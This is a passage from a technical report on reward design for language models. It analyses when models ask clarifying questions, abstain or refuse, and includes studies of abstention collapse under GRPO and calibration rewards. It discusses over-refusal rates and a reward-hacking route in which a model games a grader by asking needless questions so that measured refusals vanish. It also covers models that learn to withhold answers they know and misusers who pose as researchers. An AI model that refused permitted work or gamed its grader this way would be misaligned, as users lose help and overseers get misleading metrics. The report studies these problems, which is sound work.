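This reward gives a model little reason to ask questions. It scores the model's latest reply, and "Is this for a licensed display?" would probably score low for helpfulness because it neither does the task nor offers an alternative. GPT-5 instead put the condition into its answer, beginning its advice with "If you're working on a permitted, professional display". Like giving both years' figures in the accounts example, this saves the user a turn.

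### Asking what a request is for

A user who leaves out the year has every reason to give the right one if the model asks. But if the model asks about purpose, someone with a harmful purpose gains by hiding it.

In the phone example, suppose the model asks, "Is it your phone?" and helps everyone who says yes. All the owners say yes, and so does some share *s* of the people holding someone else's phone. With a question cost of *c*, the average reward is

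(1 − *h*) − *dhs* − *c*

At *h* = 0.1, *d* = 19 and *c* = 0.1, this comes to 0.8 − 1.9*s*. Asking beats refusing only if *s* is below 42%, so most people with bad intentions would have to reveal them when asked. If they all lie, the reward is −1.1, slightly worse than helping without asking.

People who set out to misuse a model tend to lie. Yuan and colleagues note that they often present their requests as security research or coursework, then push the model from general discussion towards usable details. If models routinely asked about purpose, more people would learn which reply gets them an answer, and *s* would rise. Asking might still reveal the intentions of people who hadn't thought to hide them. Under OpenAI's policy, its models should refuse once a user has expressed clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

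Asking about a user's purpose is more useful when the reply determines which safe answer they need. For example, the procedure to unlock a phone may differ depending on whether the user forgot their passcode, is settling a dead relative's affairs or is a parent with a child's phone. If each procedure requires proof of ownership or authority, the model doesn't have to trust the reply, because a thief who lies gets instructions for a process they can't complete.

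Even then, the model often doesn't need to ask. If a user asks how to shoot people in the dark, the model could ask whether they mean with a camera, but it could also just give advice on night photography. That advice doesn't help a gunman, and a photographer gets it without having to answer a question first.

When a legitimate user needs exactly the details that are dangerous, the model needs evidence that is harder to fake than a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for a less restricted model through verification programmes. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Both approaches change the estimate of *h* before the conversation starts, but they require paperwork from some users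 and place others under suspicion.

### Testing questions against refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether telling a model to ask clarifying questions helps it separate safe requests from unsafe ones. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation. One kind told the model to ask when the user's intent was unclear, another to answer directly when possible, and another to refuse requests that might enable harm.

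They used signal detection theory, which measures a model's ability to tell safe and unsafe requests apart separately from its general willingness to refuse. That ability, *d′*, is zero when a model refuses both kinds of request equally often. It averaged 2.46 with the prompts to answer and 2.28 with the prompts to clarify. At the average willingness to refuse measured under the prompts to answer, a *d′* of 2.46 means refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones, while a *d′* of 2.28 would mean refusing 72% and 4.5%.

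The slightly worse result for clarifying may come from the scoring. The researchers counted every reply except a refusal as a failure to refuse, so asking about an unsafe request counted against the model even if it would have refused after the user answered. Turning refusals into questions on about 6% of unsafe requests would be enough to account for the whole difference. The test also stopped at the model's first reply, so it couldn't measure whether the questions led to better decisions. The researchers tested each of the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this analysis.

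The prompts had a larger effect on willingness to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse than when told to answer. For a model with a *d′* of 2.46, the average shift would raise refusals from 75% to 82% on unsafe requests and from 4% to 6% on safe ones. Raising *d* in a reward would probably involve the same tradeoff.

Telling models to ask doesn't reliably make them ask. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Harish Gupta gave four older models 400 prompts that were vague, contradictory or nonsensical. Depending on the model, 58% to 98.8% of the replies contained a substantive answer where the model should have asked, refused or deferred. Telling the models to ask for clarification lowered the rate for only one of the four. The prompts weren't about safety, so the study doesn't show whether the same models would ask more readily when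 a request sounded dangerous.

Kim and Kumar try to resolve the doubt without asking the user. They reward a small model for exploring harmful readings of a harmful request in its private reasoning, and separately for ending with a safe answer, so that it learns to examine what a request could mean before it decides. The model refused fewer harmless requests than a comparable model trained without the exploration reward. Reasoning can uncover an innocent meaning the model had missed, but it can't establish whose phone the user is holding.

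### The three hedges side by side

| | Asking | Abstaining | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty avoided | For a wrong answer | For a wrong answer | For a harmful answer |
| Cost, and who bears it | Time and effort, for every user the model asks | The user has to look elsewhere | Harmless users get no help and may feel accused |
| Does an answer follow? | Usually, if the episode continues | No | No, though the model may offer a safe alternative |
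| How visible is the hedge to a grader? | Low: a needless question can look careful, and the grader has to work out whether the reply could have changed the answer | Medium: "I don't know" is easy to spot, but the grader has to test whether the model could have answered | High on requests known to be harmless, low on borderline ones |

Penalising refusals could lead the model to ask questions instead, because a needless question is the hardest of the three errors to detect. Take the phone request again, with *d* = 19 and a deduction of 1 for refusing a harmless user. Helping averages −1.0 and refusing −0.9. If the grader scores only the first reply, and detects only harmful answers and refusals, a question scores −0.1, which is just the deduction for asking. The model would then do best to ask every user what the request is for. The measured over-refusal rate would fall to zero, even though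 no owner would have been helped to get into their phone.

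## Can a penalty for errors teach a model to stop answering?

A penalty for errors can teach a model to stop answering under some conditions. Chow's rule identifies the requests a model should answer, but training doesn't apply the rule directly. It adjusts the model in small steps towards whatever has earned more reward, and those steps can lead the model to abstain on almost everything, including questions it would get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that this can happen and produced it in a language model within ten training steps.

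### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* is a number that training adjusts. With the three-way reward, the average reward is *m* = (1 + *w*)*p* − *w* for answering and 0 for abstaining, so the expected reward is σ(*v*)*m*. The expected reward changes with *v* at a rate of σ′(*v*)*m*, where σ′(*v*) = σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) is the slope of σ at *v*.

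The slope is steepest when the model answers half the time and almost flat when it nearly always answers or nearly always abstains. Only rollouts that contain an answer show whether answering increases reward, and a model that answers once in 20,000 attempts produces hardly any of them.

A KL penalty might seem to guard against this, since it pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and *v*₀ is the starting value of *v*, the pull is βσ′(*v*)(*v*₀ − *v*). The gap *v*₀ − *v* grows as the model drifts, but the slope shrinks much faster. The table shows both forces for a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, with *w* = 4.5, β = 0.01 and a model that starts at *v* = 2:

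| *v* | Chance of answering | Reward's push towards answering | KL penalty's pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00003 | 0.000005 |

The total KL penalty for never answering is also limited. For a model that initially answers 88% of the time, it is about 2.1β, or roughly 0.1 at the upper end of the usual range for β. A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero, but standard training doesn't use it.

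### When the collapse happens

Both forces in the table favour answering, so something else must lower *v*. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, the collapse happens only when three conditions all hold.

A penalty for errors can teach a model to stop answering only if answering everything loses reward on average. Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses *w* = 4.5, answering a hard question earns −3.125 on average and answering an easy one earns 0.725. Answering everything earns −2.36, never answering earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns 0.145. A model that goes from always answering to never answering makes 94% of the improvement it would make by learning to answer only the easy questions, so its reward curve looks like that of successful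 training.

The questions must also share a bounded readout, meaning that the model decides whether to answer using an internal signal confined to a fixed range. In the analysis, *v* is this signal times a weight, plus a constant that is the same for every question. Training on the hard questions lowers the constant, which also lowers *v* for the easy ones. If each question had its own *v*, the easy ones would settle well above zero and the hard ones well below, as Chow's rule recommends. If the signal had no upper limit, some questions would always have a signal strong enough for the model to answer them.

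Finally, abstaining must be a discrete action that the model chooses during training. This is what creates the gate and its vanishing slope.

Under these conditions, the model answers less and less, and its average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The weight on the internal signal keeps growing, and eventually the model can separate easy questions from hard ones again. But the weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, so this recovery can take far longer than a developer would train the model.

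### GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem. Once a model rarely answers, most groups of rollouts contain no answers, and a few contain one. Here is a group of eight with seven abstentions and one answer:

| The one answer | Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, *w* = 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
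| Wrong, *w* = 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, *w* = 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the loss, so dividing the loss by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. When only one of *G* rollouts answers, its advantage is always plus or minus √(*G* − 1). If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the average advantage is (2*p* − 1)√(*G* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. Every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1. At *w* = 4.5, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but training pushes it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

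Answering a question with a 70% chance of being right earns an average reward of −0.65 but an average advantage of +1.06. If the model answers often, GRPO correctly discourages these answers. The two effects balance when about one rollout per group contains an answer, so the group size determines how often the model abstains on questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right.

Some training programs discard groups in which every reward is the same and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change how far the reward moves the model per rollout, so it can't prevent the collapse. Not dividing by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold, but a model can still collapse.

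### What happened in language models

Che and colleagues tested the GRPO result by training only a four-parameter gate, using a signal from an unchanged Qwen model and answers they had already graded. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 moved the gate equally, as predicted.

They tested the collapse by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on short factual questions with *w* = 4.5. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, one that started an answer or one that refused and ended the episode. The mix of questions resembled the example above. For 80% of the questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and for the rest it was right at least 90% of the time.

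The researchers then measured the model's chance of answering on 500 easy questions held out from training. In all three training runs, the median fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

Control runs show that the hard questions were responsible. The researchers repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. At the end of the original runs, the reward's push on a set of test questions was zero and the KL penalty's pull was close to zero.

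The larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, and its median stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median of 100% by step 7,943, but the average was only 65% because some questions remained suppressed. This was a single run, so another run could recover at a very different time.

Both models belong to the same family, and the researchers chose the mix of questions to meet the first condition. The forced choice at the first token is also unusual, since most models can reason before they decide whether to answer and can phrase a refusal in many ways. The experiments don't show whether such models would collapse as easily.

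In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model that reasoned before answering, using logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With error penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model learned to abstain on most hard puzzles and few easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles by step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

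A model trained without a penalty got about 82% of these puzzles right and 15% wrong. At that accuracy, answering everything loses reward on average only when *w* is above about 5, and the two penalties that caused trouble are well above this. But the model was probably less accurate early in training, so smaller penalties may not have caused trouble even while answering everything would have lost reward.

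### Early collapse and KARL

A penalty of 1 can teach a model to stop answering if the questions are hard. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, using GRPO and the three-way reward with *w* = 1. Before training, the model got 38.7% of its test questions right, below the 50% needed for answering everything to score better than abstaining. Abstentions rose quickly in early training. In runs with batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All the rewards were then equal, so it stopped learning.

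Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common kind of group that gave any training signal about abstaining. In a group with four of each, every abstention gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer gets −1, whatever the size of the penalty. Encouraging abstention on those questions is reasonable, but the habit does harm when it spreads to questions the model can answer, as we would expect from the shared readout.

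Their method, KARL, gives abstention a different reward in each group. If at least one rollout is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. During the first stage of training, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward instead, under which a group of wrong answers and abstentions has no effect. The table shows results on the factual questions:

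| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-way reward, *w* = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL, with only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. After a first stage with no reward for abstaining, the model never abstained, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

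KARL gave more correct answers than the three-way reward, but also more wrong ones. It scores better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Both increases follow from its reward, which penalizes abstention whenever at least one rollout in the group is correct. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight all contain answers, abstaining earns more than answering only when the model's chance of being right is below about 20%. KARL avoids the collapse into abstention partly by encouraging guesses that Chow's rule would reject at *w* = 1.

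### Could a model collapse into asking?

Nobody has extended the theorem to clarifying questions, and the argument here is original reasoning rather than a published result.

If a clarifying question ends the training episode with a fixed reward, the mathematics is the same as for abstention in the method of Davidov and colleagues. The only difference is that the request goes to the user instead of an expert or a stronger model. If a clarifying question earns −*c*, then *m* + *c* replaces *m* in the gate's equation, and both forces still vanish together. With the earlier mix of questions and *c* = 0.1, always answering earns 2.26 less than always asking for clarification. A model that met the other conditions would drift towards always asking, even on the questions it gets right 95% of the time. In GRPO, a lone answer among seven clarifying questions would again have an advantage of plus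 or minus 2.65.

If the program instead scores the answer the model gives after the user's reply, answering immediately earns (1 + *w*)(*p* − *q*) + *c* more than asking. This difference is positive on clear requests and usually negative on ambiguous ones. In the earlier example, where 23% of requests are ambiguous and the model guesses right on half of those, answering every request immediately earns 0.53 less than always asking when *w* = 4.5 and *c* = 0.1. Training on the ambiguous requests could therefore teach the model to ask needless questions about clear ones.

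The theorem doesn't apply to this case as stated, because it assumes that abstaining always earns 0. A model that always asks still gives answers, which training can keep improving. The harm is also smaller, since the user eventually gets an answer and each needless question deducts only 0.1.

GRPO might even push such a model towards guessing. If seven rollouts ask and then answer correctly while one guesses, the guess has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty. With two equally likely objects left in the shop game, these cancel out on average, so GRPO doesn't discourage a rare guess. This may partly explain why the GRPO models there stopped asking too soon. It can't be the whole explanation, because ArCHer doesn't compare rollouts this way and its models also stopped too soon.

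### Stating a confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose leaving abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states how likely its answer is to be right. The developer applies a threshold only when people use the model, for example by showing "I don't know" in place of any answer below 82% confidence.

This works only if the model states its confidence honestly, so the reward uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score for stating the true probability. The Brier score is a common one. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and deducts the square of the difference between that number and the stated confidence. Here are the deductions for a model that is right 70% of the time:

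| Stated confidence | Deduction if right | Deduction if wrong | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model loses the least on average when it states its actual confidence. This depends on squaring the difference. If the program deducted the difference itself, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

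The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model can avoid any deduction by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore add 1 for a correct answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, which rises with accuracy.

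RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalty for errors. When a model states 70% confidence, it is like answering every user whose threshold is below 70% and saying "I don't know" to the rest. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a rescaled three-way reward over all possible thresholds and gets RLCR's formula if the thresholds are equally likely. One model can therefore serve both cautious and relaxed users.

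Training a stated confidence also avoids the vanishing slope. If a model states 0% on questions it gets right 95% of the time, the Brier score still pushes the number upwards at full strength, because every episode contains an answer to check. This assumes that training can adjust the number directly. If the model writes its confidence as a word or a numeral, it chooses among tokens, and the slope can vanish again. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident.

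### How well confidence training works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model had to learn to recognize when it lacked evidence. They trained another copy on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

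| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right-or-wrong | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions | Similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Two-paragraph questions | Six other subjects | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated, with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty first, but the reward mattered more. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

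On unfamiliar subjects, though, the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which is a lot for a user relying on an 82% threshold. Low calibration error also isn't enough to make a threshold useful. A model that is right 62% of the time and assigns 62% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On the two-paragraph questions, RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

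A badly balanced confidence reward can also teach a model to stop answering. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with various combinations of a correctness reward and a Brier score deduction. With the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero. When they added the correctness reward but doubled the Brier deduction, an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct earned *p*(2*p* − 1) on average. This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so giving up on hard questions scored higher than trying. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 21% to under 10% on roughly the hardest third of the difficulty range, and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Some of the models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.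 With the ordinary deduction, accuracy stayed close to that of a model rewarded only for correctness.

Che and colleagues recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier deduction. With equal weights, a model that improves from 1% to 2% accuracy gains only 0.0003 in average reward, so the reward does little to encourage early improvement. With double weight on correctness, the gain is about 0.01. When they used the double weight on the mix of questions that had caused the collapse, the share of easy questions above the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80% in the small model. It reached 98% in a single run of the larger one. They read confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

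When the penalty doesn't cause a collapse, training with it may work better than training a model to state its confidence. On competition mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR-style model with models trained to abstain under a fixed penalty for errors. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain scored higher whenever there was one. This required a separate model for each penalty. A single model given the penalty in its prompt adjusted its behaviour only weakly.

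Newer methods try to combine the advantages of both. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, so no outside program has to apply the threshold. *CalibraRL* (2026) subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for answers and bases the reward for abstaining on how reliable the group's answers are. Both methods let the model abstain during training, so they could in principle still collapse if the other conditions held.

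#### What a confidence figure leaves out

A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask a question, because it doesn't distinguish an ambiguous request from one that is too hard. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers instead of a single one. In the accounts example, such a model might give 60% to the 2019 figure and 40% to the 2018 figure. But a model that knew the year and was unsure which row of the table to read could produce the same split between two figures.

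The written analysis in RLCR may show where the model's uncertainty comes from. The instructions for the two-paragraph questions tell the model that its uncertainty may come from ambiguities in the question. However, the reward depends only on the final number, so a model gets the same reward if it names the wrong source. The Brier score could also train an estimate of *q*, the model's chance of being right after the user replies, but only in episodes where the model asks, gets a reply and then answers.

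## Does charging for questions remove the incentive?

Charging for each question can remove the incentive to ask too many, but only if the charge rises with the penalty for wrong answers and the model can tell which requests are unclear. Standard GRPO can discard the size of the charge, in which case a small charge discourages questions as strongly as a large one. Several models trained with a charge have ended up asking too few questions. The most promising method states the charge in the model's instructions and trains the model to adapt to it.

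### Keeping up with the wrong-answer penalty

To hold the break-even improvement, *c*/(1 + *w*), at some level *t*, a developer has to set *c* to *t*(1 + *w*). The table compares a fixed question cost of 0.1, as in the shop game, with the cost that would keep the threshold at 5 percentage points:

| Wrong-answer penalty (*w*) | Improvement needed if *c* = 0.1 | *c* that keeps it at 5 points |
|---|---|---|
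| 1 | 5 points | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2 points | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 point | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.5 points | 1.00 |

If a developer raises the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 19 to discourage made-up answers but leaves the penalty for asking a question unchanged, a question needs to improve the model's chance of answering correctly by only a tenth as much as before to be worth asking.

A charge that keeps pace with *w* removes the least valuable questions first, provided the model can tell which ones they are. In the earlier example, 23% of requests are ambiguous, guesses on those are right half the time, and asking every time raises accuracy by 11.5 points. At *w* = 1, a model that can't tell the requests apart does best by always asking if *c* is below 0.23 and by never asking if *c* is above that, so no charge would stop only its needless questions. A model that could tell them apart would stop asking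 needless questions at any positive charge and keep asking the needed ones until *c* reached 1.

*PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, rewards needed and unneeded questions differently. The robot earns 1 for rightly staying silent, −1 for wrongly staying silent, 1 − *c* for a needed question and −*c* for an unneeded one. An unneeded question therefore scores 1 + *c* less than silence, a much larger penalty than *c* alone. But computing this reward during training requires determining which questions were needed.

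### How GRPO can lose the size of the charge

The calculations here are original, not published results. Suppose the user has stated the year, and all four rollouts in a GRPO group give the right figure, but one of them asks a question first. If the charge for asking is *c*, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − *c*. The rollout that asks is 0.75*c* below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.433*c*. GRPO divides the difference from the average by the standard deviation, so *c* cancels, and that rollout's advantage is −1.73 however large or small the charge is.

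The charge keeps some of its effect when the other rewards in the group vary. The last column of the table uses the earlier group of two guesses and two questions for the request without a year:

| Question cost | Lone asker, all four correct | Same group, without the division | Each asker in the ambiguous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.73 | −0.0075 | +0.57 |
| 0.1 | −1.73 | −0.075 | +0.54 |
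| 0.5 | −1.73 | −0.375 | +0.33 |

Even the smallest charge takes the asker's advantage from 0 to −1.73, and raising it fiftyfold changes nothing further.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same cancellation for a different small term, a bonus or deduction of at most 0.05 for a model's style of reasoning. The weight on this term approximately cancels when every rollout agrees on the answer, but generally doesn't when the answers differ. Gwak and Ritter use a slightly different standard deviation, which would make the asker's advantage −1.5.

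Training should suppress the question on a clear request, but an ambiguous request can produce the same rewards. Suppose 80% of users who leave out the year mean 2019, and three rollouts answer for 2019 while the fourth asks. If the training program gives all four rollouts the same hidden meaning, the three guesses are either all right or all wrong. The asking rollout's advantage is −1.73 in the 80% of groups where the guesses are right and +1.73 in the 20% where they are wrong. The average is −1.04, so training makes the question less likely, even though asking has the higher average reward at *w* = 1 and *c* = 0.1.

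Both *w* and *c* cancel. As long as the guesses agree, GRPO pushes the model towards asking only when its guess is more likely to be wrong than right, even though asking has the higher expected reward at any confidence below 95%. Drawing a new meaning for each rollout helps but doesn't fix the problem, because the asker's average advantage is still −0.59.

Without the division, the asker's average advantage in this example is +0.225, so training favours the question, as it should. The charge also keeps its true scale, so a small charge has only a small effect.

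Experiments suggest that this matters, though they didn't involve questions. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents to do household tasks in a text game and added a small reward for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, this added reward accounted for nearly all the difference between their scores. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced advantages of about the same size, and all three drove the success rate to 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division, agents did as well as those trained without the extra reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar danger with length penalties, which can lead to a sudden drop in both the length and accuracy of a model's answers.

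A developer may lose little by leaving the division out. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving it out improved results when the reward was noisy, and the division has little effect when the reward is sparse and exact.

### A small charge in simulated medicine

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested a penalty for each question in a setting where they could calculate the best possible number of questions. A small medical model sees a simulated patient with chest or abdominal pain. It can ask about any of 18 findings, one at a time, before choosing one of five actions. The reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 per question. The ideal policy averages about 3.9 questions per patient.

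The model asked an average of 2.5 questions before training with GRPO and 1.8 after. Its average score on new patients still rose, from 0.251 to 0.285. Its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but the test set contained only two such patients.

In one of the two, the charge should have mattered little. The ideal policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In half of its sampled attempts, one trained model asked one question, admitted the patient and scored 0.17. Asking the other three questions would have taken 0.09 off its score but led to an action worth 0.75 more.

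In another task, the model decided whether to renew a prescription. Murphy and Saenz first trained it to imitate good questioning, after which it asked 2.8 questions per case, including too many on harmless cases. GRPO then cut the number to 1.3. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. So in this single run, training removed needed questions along with needless ones.

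None of these runs set the charge to zero, so they can't show how much of the decline it caused. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards may have contributed. If all eight rollouts in a group choose the same action for the same patient, their rewards differ only by the number of questions, and the one with the fewest questions gets the highest advantage. The model may also have used the replies poorly. A question that would help an ideal doctor by 20 points might help this model by two, and then asking less is the better policy for it, although a model that stops asking gets no practice at asking well.

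A charge can also work as intended. Song and colleagues trained a model to correct health misinformation, with a charge for each probe. They report that it used 30% fewer turns than methods that always probe and scored better after the charges were subtracted, though such methods are a weak baseline.

### Charging only for success

The charge can also take the form of a discount on correct answers. Gkountouras and Titov (2025), in *Clarification as Supervision*, introduce a method called AC-RL (adaptive-clarification reinforcement learning). A correct answer earns 1 if the model didn't ask, 0.7 if it did, and a wrong answer earns 0 either way. Asking is therefore worth 0.7*q* and answering now is worth *p*, so asking pays better when

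0.7*q* > *p*

This rule follows from their reward, although they don't state it. A question has to improve the model's chances by more on easy requests than on hard ones. If the model is 10% confident, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of a right answer to just over 14%. At 50% confidence, the chance has to rise to more than 71%. Above 70%, no question is worth asking, so in the accounts example a model 80% sure of the year would guess.

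Asking a question also barely lowers the average reward when the model is almost certain to fail either way. If its chance of being right is 1% with or without the reply, asking lowers the average reward by only 0.003. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) uses a score with the same feature for robots that search for objects. Each question reduces the score for a successful search by a factor that depends on the type of question, but a failed search scores zero however many questions the robot asked.

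AC-RL doesn't test whether the discount restrains the model that asks. In its system, a small model describes an image in words, and a larger reasoning model uses the description to solve a mathematics problem about the image. The reasoning model can ask for a missing detail, and a frozen copy of the describer replies. Training changes only the describer's first description, which is like teaching the user in the accounts example to state the year.

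Charging for questions reduced the need for them. When the researchers allowed clarification in testing, the reasoning model asked for it on 29% of problems in one benchmark and 30% in another, compared with 41% and 50% when the describer was trained on a plain right-or-wrong reward. With clarification switched off, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 43.4%, compared with 40.3% for the plain reward.

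Gkountouras and Titov also conclude that the remaining questions were more critical, but their figures show only that the model asked about harder problems. The figures are accuracy on all problems minus accuracy on the problems where the model asked.

### Stating the charge in the prompt

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* trains one model to work with many different penalties. Two copies of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, talk to each other. One plays the user and is given the intended meaning of the request. The other plays the assistant and is given the request, the penalty for asking a question, and the penalty for each word in its final answer.

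The assistant can ask a question, answer for one meaning, or answer for several meanings at once. It may ask at most one question and must then answer. If it gives several answers, the simulated user picks out the relevant one. The reward is

accuracy − *α* × questions − *β* × words

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of the user's final answer match the right one. The researchers used question costs of 0, 2 and 20, and word costs of 0.1, 0.7 and 5. A question cost of 20 corresponds to *c* = 0.2 on the scale used so far. Wrong answers earn nothing and carry no further penalty, so *w* is zero, and a question pays if it raises accuracy by more than *α* points.

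For each request, the program samples 192 conversations, spread over the different costs and meanings. For each pair of costs, it finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the meanings. It then trains the assistant to imitate the best conversations that followed that sequence, rather than using GRPO. Averaging keeps a few lucky guesses from counting as evidence against asking, and no step cancels out the size of the charge. The researchers repeat the process three times.

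They tested the model on questions about financial tables and on trivia questions, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The results table shows accuracy averaged over all the costs, with the share of conversations in which the model asked a clarifying question in brackets. The prompted model received the same instructions and reasoned about which action would earn the most, but had no training on the task.

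| Requests | Always answer | Always ask first | Prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, ambiguous | 14.3 | 16.3 | 16.4 (54%) | 19.9 (40%) |
| Trivia, clear | 35.6 | 31.9 | 29.1 (48%) | 41.3 (26%) |
| Tables, ambiguous | 52.3 | 62.7 | 50.0 (16%) | 65.7 (43%) |
| Tables, clear | 71.5 | 68.9 | 68.4 (5%) | 79.5 (21%) |

The trained model was the most accurate in every row and asked more often when the request was ambiguous. On trivia, the prompted model asked too often, about half the time whether or not the request was clear, and training reduced the rate. On ambiguous questions about tables, where asking first raises accuracy by about 10 points, the prompted model seldom asked, and training more than doubled the rate.

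Training also raised how often the model asked for clarification on clear requests about tables, from 5% to 21%. These questions may not be needless, because a third of the conversations had no penalty for asking, and without a penalty a question lowers the reward only if it leads to a worse answer. Even a policy that picked the best sequence of actions in hindsight asked on 16% of these requests.

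The trained model asked less as the stated cost of a question rose, and gave fewer multiple answers as the cost of words rose. The prompted model didn't respond this way. On trivia, a version without the reasoning step asked more when questions cost more. At costs the trained model had never seen in training, its rates fell between those for the neighbouring costs it had trained on.

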